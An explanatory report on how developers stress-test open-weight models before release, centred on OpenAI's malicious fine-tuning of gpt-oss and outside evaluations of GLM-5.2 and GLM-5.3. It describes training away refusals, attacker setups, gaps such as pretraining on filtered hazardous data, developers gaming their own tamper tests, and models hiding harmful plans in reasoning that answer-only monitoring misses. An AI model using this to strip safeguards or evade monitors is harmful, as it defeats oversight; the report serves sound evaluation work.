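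The Act provides a defence for people who act to prevent or investigate crime, but the accused has to prove it, so few companies would want to rely on it for routine testing. The offence itself poses less risk to ordinary developers. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the law, says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers when offenders misuse their models.

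Developers can instead test the two capabilities separately, by measuring how readily a model produces adult nudity, as *SteerDiff* does, and checking whether it can draw realistic children in ordinary scenes. A model that can't produce nudity probably can't produce most abuse images either. But if a model has both capabilities, these tests don't show whether a safeguard against combining them works. Developers can also check the training data against hash lists and test whether a prompt filter blocks forbidden requests before the model generates anything. Those checks are useful, but they don't measure what the weights can produce.

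Black Forest Labs gave Cinder's labellers criteria for recognising potential abuse images in the models' output. It hasn't explained what legal arrangements covered those tests, so another developer can't simply copy them.

### The UK scheme for authorised testers

In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and charities to test whether models can generate child abuse images. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names the Internet Watch Foundation as a possible tester. The power became law in the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

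The Act doesn't authorise anyone by itself. Ministers must first make regulations that set out the defence and its conditions, then choose the testers. The planned defence also covers tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. It could let approved organisations possess abuse-image generators for testing, which would help with worst-case tests. In a policy paper, the UK government also considered making serious breaches of the safety conditions by authorised testers a crime punishable by a fine.

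As of early December 2026, the government did not appear to have made the regulations or named any testers, so a developer preparing an open release in Britain can't yet rely on the scheme. Once the scheme is running, an authorised tester could attack a private copy of the model before publication, when the developer can still retrain it or withhold the weights.

### The EU ban

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers selling, deploying or using such a system in the EU, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement.

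The ban can reach further than the British offence. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that it covers both systems designed for these purposes and services without sufficient protection against such misuse. For open image models, fine-tuning like that in FLUX.2 might be sufficient if a fix only has to stop ordinary prompts, but there is no evidence that any fix described here would be sufficient if it also has to survive deliberate modification. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until January 8, 2027.

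Enforcement of the EU's ban on sexualised deepfakes started slowly. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays reporting by Politico. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators they needed to enforce the AI Act. The ban followed an outcry over Grok, a hosted chatbot that had produced sexualised images of real people.

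## Testing the worst case: OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

The developer of a language model can build a dangerous version in private and test what it can do, which the law makes very difficult for image models. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, and called the method malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. They later presented the study at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

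OpenAI examined whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to "High" capability, a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. It concluded that an attacker could not, relying mainly on a comparison with o3, a closed model it had already rated below High. OpenAI also examined whether the release would give people much more help with biological weapons than the open models they could already download. After comparing gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, it concluded that the release would not.

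Another developer could follow the same procedure:

1. Decide what skills, money and data the attacker has.
2. Train a private copy of the model to stop refusing.
3. Train the copy further in the dangerous field, with the tools an attacker would use.
4. Measure what it can do.
5. Compare the results with a capability threshold and with models already available.

The framework also tracks a third kind of risk, AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI did no special fine-tuning for this, because the ordinary training of gpt-oss already included many software and research tasks. It tested the model on such tasks, and o3 and o4-mini did better.

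### What the imagined attacker has

OpenAI's imagined attacker understands machine learning, has good post-training software, can collect specialist data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That limit is necessary because someone who could build one would gain little from the release.

Lack of money alone wouldn't stop such an attacker from doing a full training run, since the computing would cost about $8.4 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The assumption therefore depends on the attacker lacking other things, such as the necessary data and experience.

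OpenAI gave this attacker the reinforcement-learning system behind its o-series reasoning models, an advantage few outsiders could match. It also ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting. If the attacker still gets poor results under these conditions, that is more reassuring than poor results from a quick attempt with public software.

But the scenario leaves out some people with more resources. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and publishes the new weights, which other people then train further. Even if the start-up meant no harm, an attacker could start from its improved model without paying for the retraining. OpenAI treated that case as outside the study.

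### Training away the refusals

OpenAI added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying. This cut the model's refusal rate to nearly 0%, while its general ability stayed about the same.

One of OpenAI's tests requires long answers about developing a biological threat. Human experts score about 20%, and the released gpt-oss models score about 0% because they always refuse. After OpenAI removed the refusals, the model could bring together relevant information on every stage of the process, as could R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to OpenAI's model card.

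Removing refusals made no difference to the results of the hacking tests, because the original model never refused them. The tests use competition puzzles and simulated networks, which resemble legitimate security work. They measure what the model can do once it agrees to help, but not whether it would help a user who openly stated a criminal purpose.

### Training in biology and hacking

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser while working on problems, and trained it further on specialist material from human experts. For hacking, OpenAI used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The model could browse the web and run commands on a computer with common security tools installed.

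A model with a browser can easily cheat, since people publish solutions to many of these challenges. A developer might then mistake a copied solution for skill and withhold a harmless model. To prevent cheating, Wallace and colleagues had o3 search for websites with solutions and blocked every one it found. They also blocked pages that contained the answer or, in most cases, the challenge's name. They found no cheating in the runs they observed. On some of the biology tests, OpenAI used a classifier to flag suspicious browsing, and staff checked what it flagged.

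### How much better the model became at biology

The fine-tuned model did better on biology than the released one, but most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser rather than from the specialist training. Removing refusals is cheap, and OpenAI built gpt-oss to work with a browsing tool, so an attacker with a small budget could get most of the improvement that OpenAI got with its own training system.

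OpenAI compared the models with human experts on several tests. In this table, "all models" includes the fine-tuned gpt-oss, o3 and the rival open models that OpenAI tested.

| Test | What it asks | Human scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | Median expert 42%, consensus of experts 54% | All models below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in an unpublished procedure | 80th percentile of experts 36.4% | All models below |
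| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions that usually require hands-on experience or contacts in the field | 80th percentile of experts 63%, consensus of experts 80% | All models between the two |
| Virology troubleshooting | Diagnose problems in virus experiments | Average expert 40% | All models above |

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's internal tests. The exception is the tacit-knowledge test, where Wallace and colleagues report gpt-oss one point ahead, but OpenAI's model card lists o3 as the best performer. One point makes no practical difference, but the two documents should agree on which model scored higher.

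The choice of human score matters more. On the tacit knowledge questions, all the models beat the 80th-percentile expert, who did better than about four-fifths of the others. None beat the consensus score, which uses the experts' most common answer to each question. A developer could therefore report the same result as better or worse than the experts.

Comparing gpt-oss with o3 helps only if OpenAI rated o3 correctly. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on every biology test but one of the four, ProtocolQA. That gave a single 108-question test a lot of influence over whether a model counted as High. If ProtocolQA was too hard for reasons unrelated to real laboratory work, both o3 and gpt-oss might have looked safer than they were.

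OpenAI reduced this dependence by creating TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also scored below the expert threshold. Biologists wrote procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't available online, then introduced errors. A model can't find the answers on the web or remember them from its training data, so the test gives better evidence of practical understanding. But only 12 experts set the human score, so the 80th percentile depends on how two or three of them happened to do.

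gpt-oss also can't read images, and OpenAI counts this as a limit on its usefulness in a laboratory, where people often need to interpret a picture of a result. The limit is real but not very strong. A user could describe the picture in words, or have a different model describe it.

### Compared with other open models

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also tested the fine-tuned model for OpenAI. On its question sets, the model scored about 3 to 5 percentage points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio then tried longer tasks, including biological design problems, work by AI agents and manual red-teaming. The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1 but was less reliable and thorough than o3.

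A lead of 3 to 5 points is small for tests of this size. One test, on virology, had 101 text-only questions, so each point is about one question. If a model gets half the questions right, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 101), or about 5 points. Testing both models on the same questions reduces that uncertainty, as does finding a similar lead on several tests. The result is good evidence that gpt-oss was not far ahead of R1, but weak evidence for the exact size of the gap.

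R1 was the main comparison when the work began. OpenAI added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 after they came out partway through. It found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and found that no open model was consistently best at biology. OpenAI made this comparison internally, whereas SecureBio had tested against R1.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models the way it fine-tuned gpt-oss, saying it lacked the capacity to do so for every model. The rivals also had no browser on the long biological threat questions. Both differences favoured gpt-oss, so if Kimi K2 still matched it, an attacker who gave Kimi K2 the same training and tools would probably do at least as well as one using gpt-oss. The comparison therefore tends to overstate what gpt-oss adds, which is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

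Test scores don't measure some things an attacker cares about, such as how often a model makes things up and how easy it is to fine-tune and run. Because gpt-oss-120b runs on a single processor, an attacker might prefer it to a model that scores slightly higher but needs many.

### Little improvement at hacking

After fine-tuning on hacking challenges, the model did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 percentage points below o3. OpenAI didn't report the model's scores on the school and college challenges because it had trained the model on them.

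The browser also helped little. According to an automated classifier, the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of runs, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

Wallace and colleagues also tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions by a more capable model, a forerunner of o3. In another experiment, gpt-oss proposed several next steps and chose the best. None of the extra methods added more than four points, and none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. Trying several methods makes the result more convincing, since a single failure might only mean that the researchers had picked a poor method.

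Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses rather than a lack of hacking skill. It wasted time on slow commands, misunderstood the limits of its tools, and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out long tasks, so it wasn't surprised that training on hacking challenges didn't fix these habits. But a better general-purpose agent could also be a better hacker. A company that fine-tuned gpt-oss to manage its time and tools well for ordinary software work might improve the model's hacking more than training on the 264 challenges did.

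OpenAI also tested the model on five simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, where it had to plan and carry out a whole operation, linking several weaknesses. No model, including o3, succeeded on its own.

The published accounts disagree about whether any model succeeded when OpenAI gave it hints in the form of a rough plan. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", so some runs with hints succeeded. The model card reports that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints", and a later web edition, OpenAI's *gpt oss*, still has that sentence. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss, which could explain different results for that model but not the conflicting statements about all the models. This matters because an attacker may be able to write a rough plan and need the model only to carry it out.

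Even the zero successes without hints are less conclusive than they look, because OpenAI ran only 30 trials per test. If all 30 fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, using the same 95% bound as for violation rates. A model that succeeded at that rate would have about a 70% chance of at least one success in 12 tries. The zeros across five networks make it unlikely that the rate is that high on all of them, but 30 trials can't rule it out for any single network.

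### Counting repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, so OpenAI reported its main hacking scores as pass@12. In general, pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a single task with success rate *p*, and attempts that don't affect each other, the chance that all *k* fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Therefore:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a challenge on 5% of attempts has a pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, of 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Reporting only the 5% rate would badly understate what a patient attacker could do.

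The formula works for a single task but not for the average success rate across a whole test. Suppose a test has two challenges, an easy one that the model solves half the time and a hard one that it solves once in a thousand tries. The model's average success rate is about 25%, and putting that figure into the formula gives a pass@10 of 94%. The true average pass@10 is about 50%, because ten attempts almost always solve the easy challenge and almost never solve the hard one.

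Wallace and colleagues therefore fitted an adjusted curve to the scores on professional challenges:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

The extra number, α, accounts for later attempts that repeat the mistakes of earlier ones. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would help only as much as 10 independent ones. The researchers used this curve to estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to score 75%.

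That estimate is rough because the model card describes 16 attempts at each challenge, and a curve that fits the first 16 could be far off at 367. If the remaining challenges are beyond the model's ability, even thousands of attempts might not be enough.

Whether 367 attempts would deter anyone depends on the target. Someone looking for flaws in open-source software can run the attempts on their own machines, where nobody will notice. At an assumed $5 each, all 367 would cost less than $2,000. Someone attacking a company's live network would probably set off alarms long before the 367th attempt.

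Repeated attempts also help only if the attacker can recognise success. In a hacking challenge, finding the hidden text proves that the attempt worked. A person who gets 367 different answers about a laboratory procedure has to work out which one is right, and testing each in the lab could take years.

### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies how AI agents exploit software flaws, to review the method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details about the training data and tools, and results from a trial of the method on o4-mini. They also had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss after receiving the reviewers' advice, which is better than asking for comments once the work is finished.

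OpenAI counts 22 recommendations and says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. In response, it corrected ProtocolQA, which had overestimated the models' performance, and ran the test again on all the models. It gave gpt-oss more practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures, which made the simulated attacker stronger. It also reported separately how often the model failed because it refused and how often it failed because it didn't know the answer.

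OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations:

- **Retry more widely.** A reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts and keep the best one on all its tests. OpenAI had done this on some tests and expected little benefit from repeating the rest.
- **Drop ProtocolQA from the threshold.** The reviewer thought it covered real laboratory troubleshooting poorly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.
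- **Combine open and closed models.** An attacker could ask a stronger closed model for most of the work and use gpt-oss only for the parts it refuses. OpenAI replied that its closed models hardly ever refused the test questions, so combining them would show little.

The last reply is correct about the tests but also shows a weakness in them. Closed models rarely refuse these questions because most of the questions are harmless substitutes for the tasks a real attacker would need to do. OpenAI would need more realistic questions to find out how much an attacker could gain by using two models together.

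METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17. In its table, METR lists eight as implemented, including five of the six urgent ones. METR considers the sixth, on the criteria for High capability, only partly addressed. The two counts would match if OpenAI counted that recommendation as adopted.

The figures for urgency are harder to reconcile. If METR marked six recommendations as urgent and all the reviewers together marked 12, then the other reviewers marked six, but they made only five recommendations between them. OpenAI may have combined or relabelled some recommendations, though neither organisation explains the mismatch.

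### The limits on METR's review

METR reviewed whether the experiments were a good way to find out what an attacker could achieve. It did not assess the full range of gpt-oss's capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This deadline made the advice easier to act on but ruled out some of the most demanding improvements, such as collecting a very large dataset.

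METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but it did remove one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage described differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. It concerned the capability thresholds, which were also the subject of METR's main remaining complaint.

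METR had asked OpenAI to state clearly what results would lead it to classify a model as High, and to justify those criteria. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". When METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability, meaning thresholds recorded before it saw the results. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them, or how it had recorded them.

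OpenAI publishes some of its criteria, such as the 36.4% expert score that its model card gives as an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench. But an outsider can't tell how many such scores a model has to beat, or what happens if it beats three and misses the fourth, as o3 did.

There is a reasonable case for using judgement. A fixed rule based on the early version of ProtocolQA would have relied on inflated scores, and no rule can anticipate every faulty test. But a company that wants to release a model has a reason to interpret mixed results favourably, and if its thresholds stay private, outsiders can't check whether it did. METR would prefer OpenAI to publish its thresholds once and not revise them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests that developers could update their thresholds regularly, as long as they share the new ones with the public or outside reviewers before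 testing starts.

SecureBio reviewed the method, supplied some of the questions and ran its own tests. Its experience made it well suited to the work, but it was partly checking a study that used its own materials. In a later statement of its principles, SecureBio says it follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum to keep its assessments independent.

### Where the test could be wrong

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Their training sets were fairly small and uneven. The hacking set had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software, which are what an attacker would most like to find. The experiment doesn't show whether specialist training had limited benefit because gpt-oss had little left to gain or because the researchers didn't have enough good material.

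The model also used simple tools, mostly a browser or a command line. Other researchers have built systems in which one model tracks a long operation and assigns tasks to several others. Such a system might help with the poor planning that limited gpt-oss at hacking. People can also connect a downloaded model to tools that didn't exist when its developer tested it, so what they can do with the same weights may increase for years after release.

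OpenAI did not try renewed pretraining, in which an attacker would train gpt-oss on a large amount of additional text before fine-tuning it. The researchers suggest that training on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out might improve the model more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning is good at teaching a model to use information it has already learned, but many dangerous tasks require extensive knowledge. Training on the withheld data took little compute in the protein-model experiments, so a worst-case test of a model with filtered data should include it.

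These omissions all tend to make gpt-oss look safer than it might be. OpenAI's strong training system and the weaker treatment of the rival models have the opposite effect. Nobody has measured how far these errors cancel out, so the gap between a model's score and the threshold has to be large enough to allow for them. The gap was wide for hacking, because gpt-oss couldn't complete any of the simulated operations alone, but much narrower for biology, because the model already beat some of the expert scores.

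The study's conclusions became slightly narrower in its published form. The abstract from August 2025 says the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The ICLR version says the results led the researchers to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

### Running the test at another company

A developer can copy this study's design more easily than it can match OpenAI's resources. If the developer's training methods are worse than a capable attacker's, its test will show only what a weaker attacker could do. The developer could hire outside specialists or rent a better system, but it should describe the attacker it simulated rather than claim to have tested the worst case.

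OpenAI also had o3, a stronger model it had already tested thoroughly. A company without such a model for comparison would depend more on human experts. It should recruit enough of them that one or two unusual scores don't change the result, and choose which human score counts as the threshold before it sees the model's results.

The developer must keep the fine-tuned copy secure, because anyone who steals it gets a model that already complies with harmful requests and has had specialist training. OpenAI said it would not release its own copies.

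OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which left time to act on a bad result before release. But further training after the tests could improve the model's general abilities, and with them its ability to cause harm. A developer that tests early should repeat at least its most important tests on the exact weights it intends to publish.

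## What other developers test and publish

OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is still unusual. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the US research organisation RAND, reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. The review compared those practices with four criteria for "proportional evaluation" (PE1 to PE4), which takes account of the risks specific to open weights. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

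The one family was probably gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, and Casper also worked on the RAND review. This inference holds only if RAND's criteria require such a test.

Paskov and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models. For an open release, the developer also has to estimate how dangerous the worst altered version could be. Tse and colleagues, who draw on the RAND review, have their own list of what an evaluation for open release should include:

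- Attacks on a copy of the model, using fine-tuning, pruning, weight editing, merging with other models and any other changes an outsider could make.
- Auditors with full access to the weights and internal states, since an auditor who can only send prompts can't try those attacks.
- A comparison with the tools and models people already have.
- A new test whenever the developer makes a material change to the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the form of release.

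Ordinary testing, in which people send prompts and grade the replies, sets only a lower limit on how badly an altered model can behave.

### "Not done" and "not published"

Outside reviewers can count only the tests that developers disclose. If a company tests its model by fine-tuning it to misbehave but keeps the results private, its model card will look the same as that of a company that never ran the test. RAND's count is therefore better evidence of which tests developers publish than of which they run.

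If the developer skipped the test, nobody knows what an altered copy can do until somebody makes one. If it ran the test but kept the results private, it may have released the model knowing about a danger that hospitals, banks and governments could have prepared for.

Some developers may skip the test because, as Casper and colleagues found, it has no standard procedure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for testing under malicious fine-tuning but acknowledges that it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Trying every attack would also take too much computing, because even one kind of fine-tuning can vary in its data, speed, length and algorithm. These explanations come from researchers, not from the developers. They don't justify running no test at all, since a developer could run a few common attacks and say which ones it left out.

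OpenAI published scores for its altered gpt-oss without releasing the altered copy. Developers worried about advertising a weakness can do the same, reporting the danger without giving anyone the means to cause it. OpenAI also said that it had not fine-tuned gpt-oss specifically for AI research, and explained why. One sentence like that in a model card is enough for readers to distinguish work that was not done from work that was not published.

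Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tests could also encourage developers to game their own. A company that chooses its own attacks can add a superficial safeguard that stops those attacks, then report that its model resists tampering. RepNoise and TAR show how easily this could happen without intent to mislead, because their protection shrank when outsiders changed small details of the attack.

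### Microsoft's "break-fix" rounds for Phi-3

An older example shows what a developer can publish about ordinary retraining. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, described how Microsoft prepared its small Phi-3 language models for release. In each round of this "break-fix" cycle, the company:

1. assembled training data aimed at known failures;
2. trained the model on it with DPO, which Meta also used for Llama 3;
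3. ran safety benchmarks;
4. had a red team attack the new version;
5. identified the remaining weaknesses, which guided the data for the next round.

Microsoft had one team look for the model's failures and another fix them. The paper credits 12 people on the model team, 17 on the company's AI red team, and staff from its Office of Responsible AI. This separation is useful because someone who has spent weeks fixing a failure has a motive to believe that the fix works.

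Haider and colleagues concluded that the cycle significantly reduced the harmful content the Phi-3 models produced in a range of scenarios. They also wrote that the models still had the same basic limitations as other modern language models, and encouraged users to consider further protections for their own uses.

All five steps improve or attack the model as Microsoft trained it. None involves fine-tuning a copy as an attacker or a careless customiser would, so success in the cycle doesn't show whether the fixes would survive it. A developer using the cycle could add a sixth step, briefly fine-tuning each new version on harmless data and on harmful data, then repeating the red team's prompts.

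### Google and DeepSeek

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared how eight AI companies protected their models' weights and safeguards. It listed no tamper-resistant safeguards for any of the open models it covered: OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok 1, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

This comparison covers the safeguards developers built into their models, not the tests they ran. OpenAI therefore gets the same entry as the others, even though it had measured what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into. The institute also cited mostly download pages and launch posts, so it could have missed safeguards that developers never announced. Most of these models have successors, and the entries for Gemma 3 and GLM-4.6 don't cover what Google did for Gemma 4 or what Z.ai did for later versions of GLM.

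Google's control over fine-tuning depends on who holds the weights. Google lets customers fine-tune several of its closed Gemini models through its cloud service, and the institute found safety mitigations in place there. Google can inspect a customer's training data on its own servers, or test the resulting model before the customer uses it. It can't do either when someone downloads the open weights of Gemma and fine-tunes them on their own computer.

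DeepSeek submitted its account of R1 to *Nature*, which published it in September 2025. Tse and colleagues consider such peer review good practice because outside experts can question the company's claims. They also cite the paper on two dangers: a jailbroken model that reasons well is likely to give more practical harmful advice, and people who fine-tune the model can weaken its protections further.

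A warning like that is useful to a business choosing a model, but the business still needs to know how much fine-tuning it takes to weaken R1's safeguards and how dangerous the resulting model is. DeepSeek may have measured this privately before the release, but Casper and colleagues knew of no published test.

RAND's review stopped at April 2026, so it doesn't cover stronger open models released later, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Rival companies have published some test results for Moonshot's models, including OpenAI's for Kimi K2 and Meta's for Kimi K3. But rivals choose tests to help judge their own models, and OpenAI did not fine-tune Kimi K2 as an attacker would.

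### Outside tests of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and several outside organisations tested it within weeks. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that the model refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (work that could serve medicine or weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI judged that GLM-5.2 trailed two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months in both areas.

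SaferAI ran its tests through Z.ai's own interface. Any filter Z.ai may have placed between users and the model didn't stop these requests. Downloaded weights don't include such a filter, so there is little reason to expect downloaded copies to refuse more often.

An attacker would have no refusals to remove for tasks like these, so SaferAI's scores already measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. They don't measure what it could do after extra specialist training, which an attacker could still add. The absence of refusals also needs careful interpretation, because some hacking tests resemble legitimate security work, and even gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests OpenAI used.

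Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own machines. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests: short technical tasks, attacks with several stages, and open-ended searches for flaws in real targets. The model did best on the short tasks. It solved three that required it to link several steps, debug software at a low level, and change its approach after a first attempt failed. Irregular also found that the model was strong at reverse engineering and writing custom attack code.

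Irregular ran the weights directly, so no company's servers could have altered the results, which makes them more relevant to an open release. However, GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters and needs far more hardware than gpt-oss-120b. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Small-time criminals could still rent access from a company that hosts the model, though that company could monitor them.

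### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, finished its own evaluation of GLM-5.2 on July 8. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months old.

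The UK AI Security Institute reached much the same view. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* ranks GLM-5.2 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking at the time of testing. The model matched Opus 4.6 on the institute's narrower hacking tasks, but on other tests it was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which would put it about seven months behind.

Two governments and two private testers used different tasks and all found the model capable at hacking, so the finding doesn't depend on one faulty benchmark. The evidence on safeguards is less consistent, as CAISI called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", whereas SaferAI recorded no refusals. Both results can be right, because SaferAI's figure covers only hacking and biology tasks, while CAISI's verdict covers security as well as safeguards.

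GLM-5.2's lead over other open models also weakens a common defence of open releases. Meta argued that Muse Glimmer added little danger because people could already download a more capable model. Z.ai probably couldn't have argued the same for GLM-5.2, at least for general ability. Closed models of similar ability existed, but their developers could filter requests and ban users, so GLM-5.2 may have helped attackers who couldn't get past those controls.

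CAISI's assessment came 22 days after the release, too late to change the published weights. The findings could still help Z.ai with its next model and help defenders learn what attackers now have. The UK institute sees the delay between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before comparable hacking skills become available without the same safeguards. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had recorded. If open models stay four to seven months behind, defenders would have until some time between August and November to prepare for open models with similar skills.

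Governments could do more if they tested the weights before release. The US has a voluntary programme for reviewing AI models, but it apparently excludes open-weight models, including Chinese models and those from American companies such as Meta and Reflection AI (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). The government has disclosed little about the programme, so there may be exceptions. If MacCarthy is right, the programme leaves out the models that most need early review, because their developers can't withdraw them after release.

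### Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3

Z.ai did more before publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3. On August 14, 2026, the company announced that it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Few developers have publicly given a specific dangerous ability as their reason for delaying an open release.

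Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered the model through its API, and published the weights last. It also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The article contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

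Two weeks is long enough for partners to find serious failures and for the developer to do some further fine-tuning, but too short to filter the data and pretrain the model again.

Z.ai later wrote its open-weight risk framework with Concordia AI, as part of the group led by Tse. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release and calls testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before any open release. It describes GLM-5.3's safety evaluations only in general terms and doesn't mention a fine-tuned copy. Z.ai may have tested one, but the framework doesn't show that GLM-5.3 met this standard.

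The framework also recommends that developers state in the model card whether a model uses extended internal reasoning, whether safety monitoring covered all of that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains. A developer that checked only the answers could miss a model that planned something harmful in its reasoning and then gave an acceptable reply. With this information, businesses that download and run the model would know which checks they had to add themselves.

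## Deciding whether to release

After retraining and testing, a developer will usually have some findings left that it couldn't fix. It can publish the weights anyway, publish a smaller or less capable model, offer the model only on its own servers, delay the release, or withhold the model. It can later reverse any of these choices except publishing weights. A developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is therefore has good reason to wait, provided it uses the time to find out.

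### What the developer gives up with each option

Releasing a smaller model reduces some risks much more than others. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, they scored 62.4% and 60.7%. The smaller model knew far fewer obscure facts but was almost as good at programming. Releasing only a small model might therefore greatly reduce the risk from a red-team finding that depends on specialist biology, though a web browser could supply some of the missing facts. It would probably do little to reduce the risk from a finding about hacking.

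Hosting keeps the developer's filters and monitoring in place, but users can't run the model privately, and the provider can change or retire it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest a compromise in which developers would give some weights only to verified users, for approved purposes. A single leaked copy would turn this restricted release into an open one, so it suits only recipients who can protect the weights.

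Withholding a model can also leave ordinary users worse off, because they may choose a less safe one instead. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites a 2025 US government test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. In the same study, gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so a business that builds an assistant on gpt-oss instead of DeepSeek may be safer. Releasing a safer model doesn't reduce deliberate misuse in the same way, since attackers can pick whichever model is easiest to misuse.

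### OpenAI's delay in July 2025

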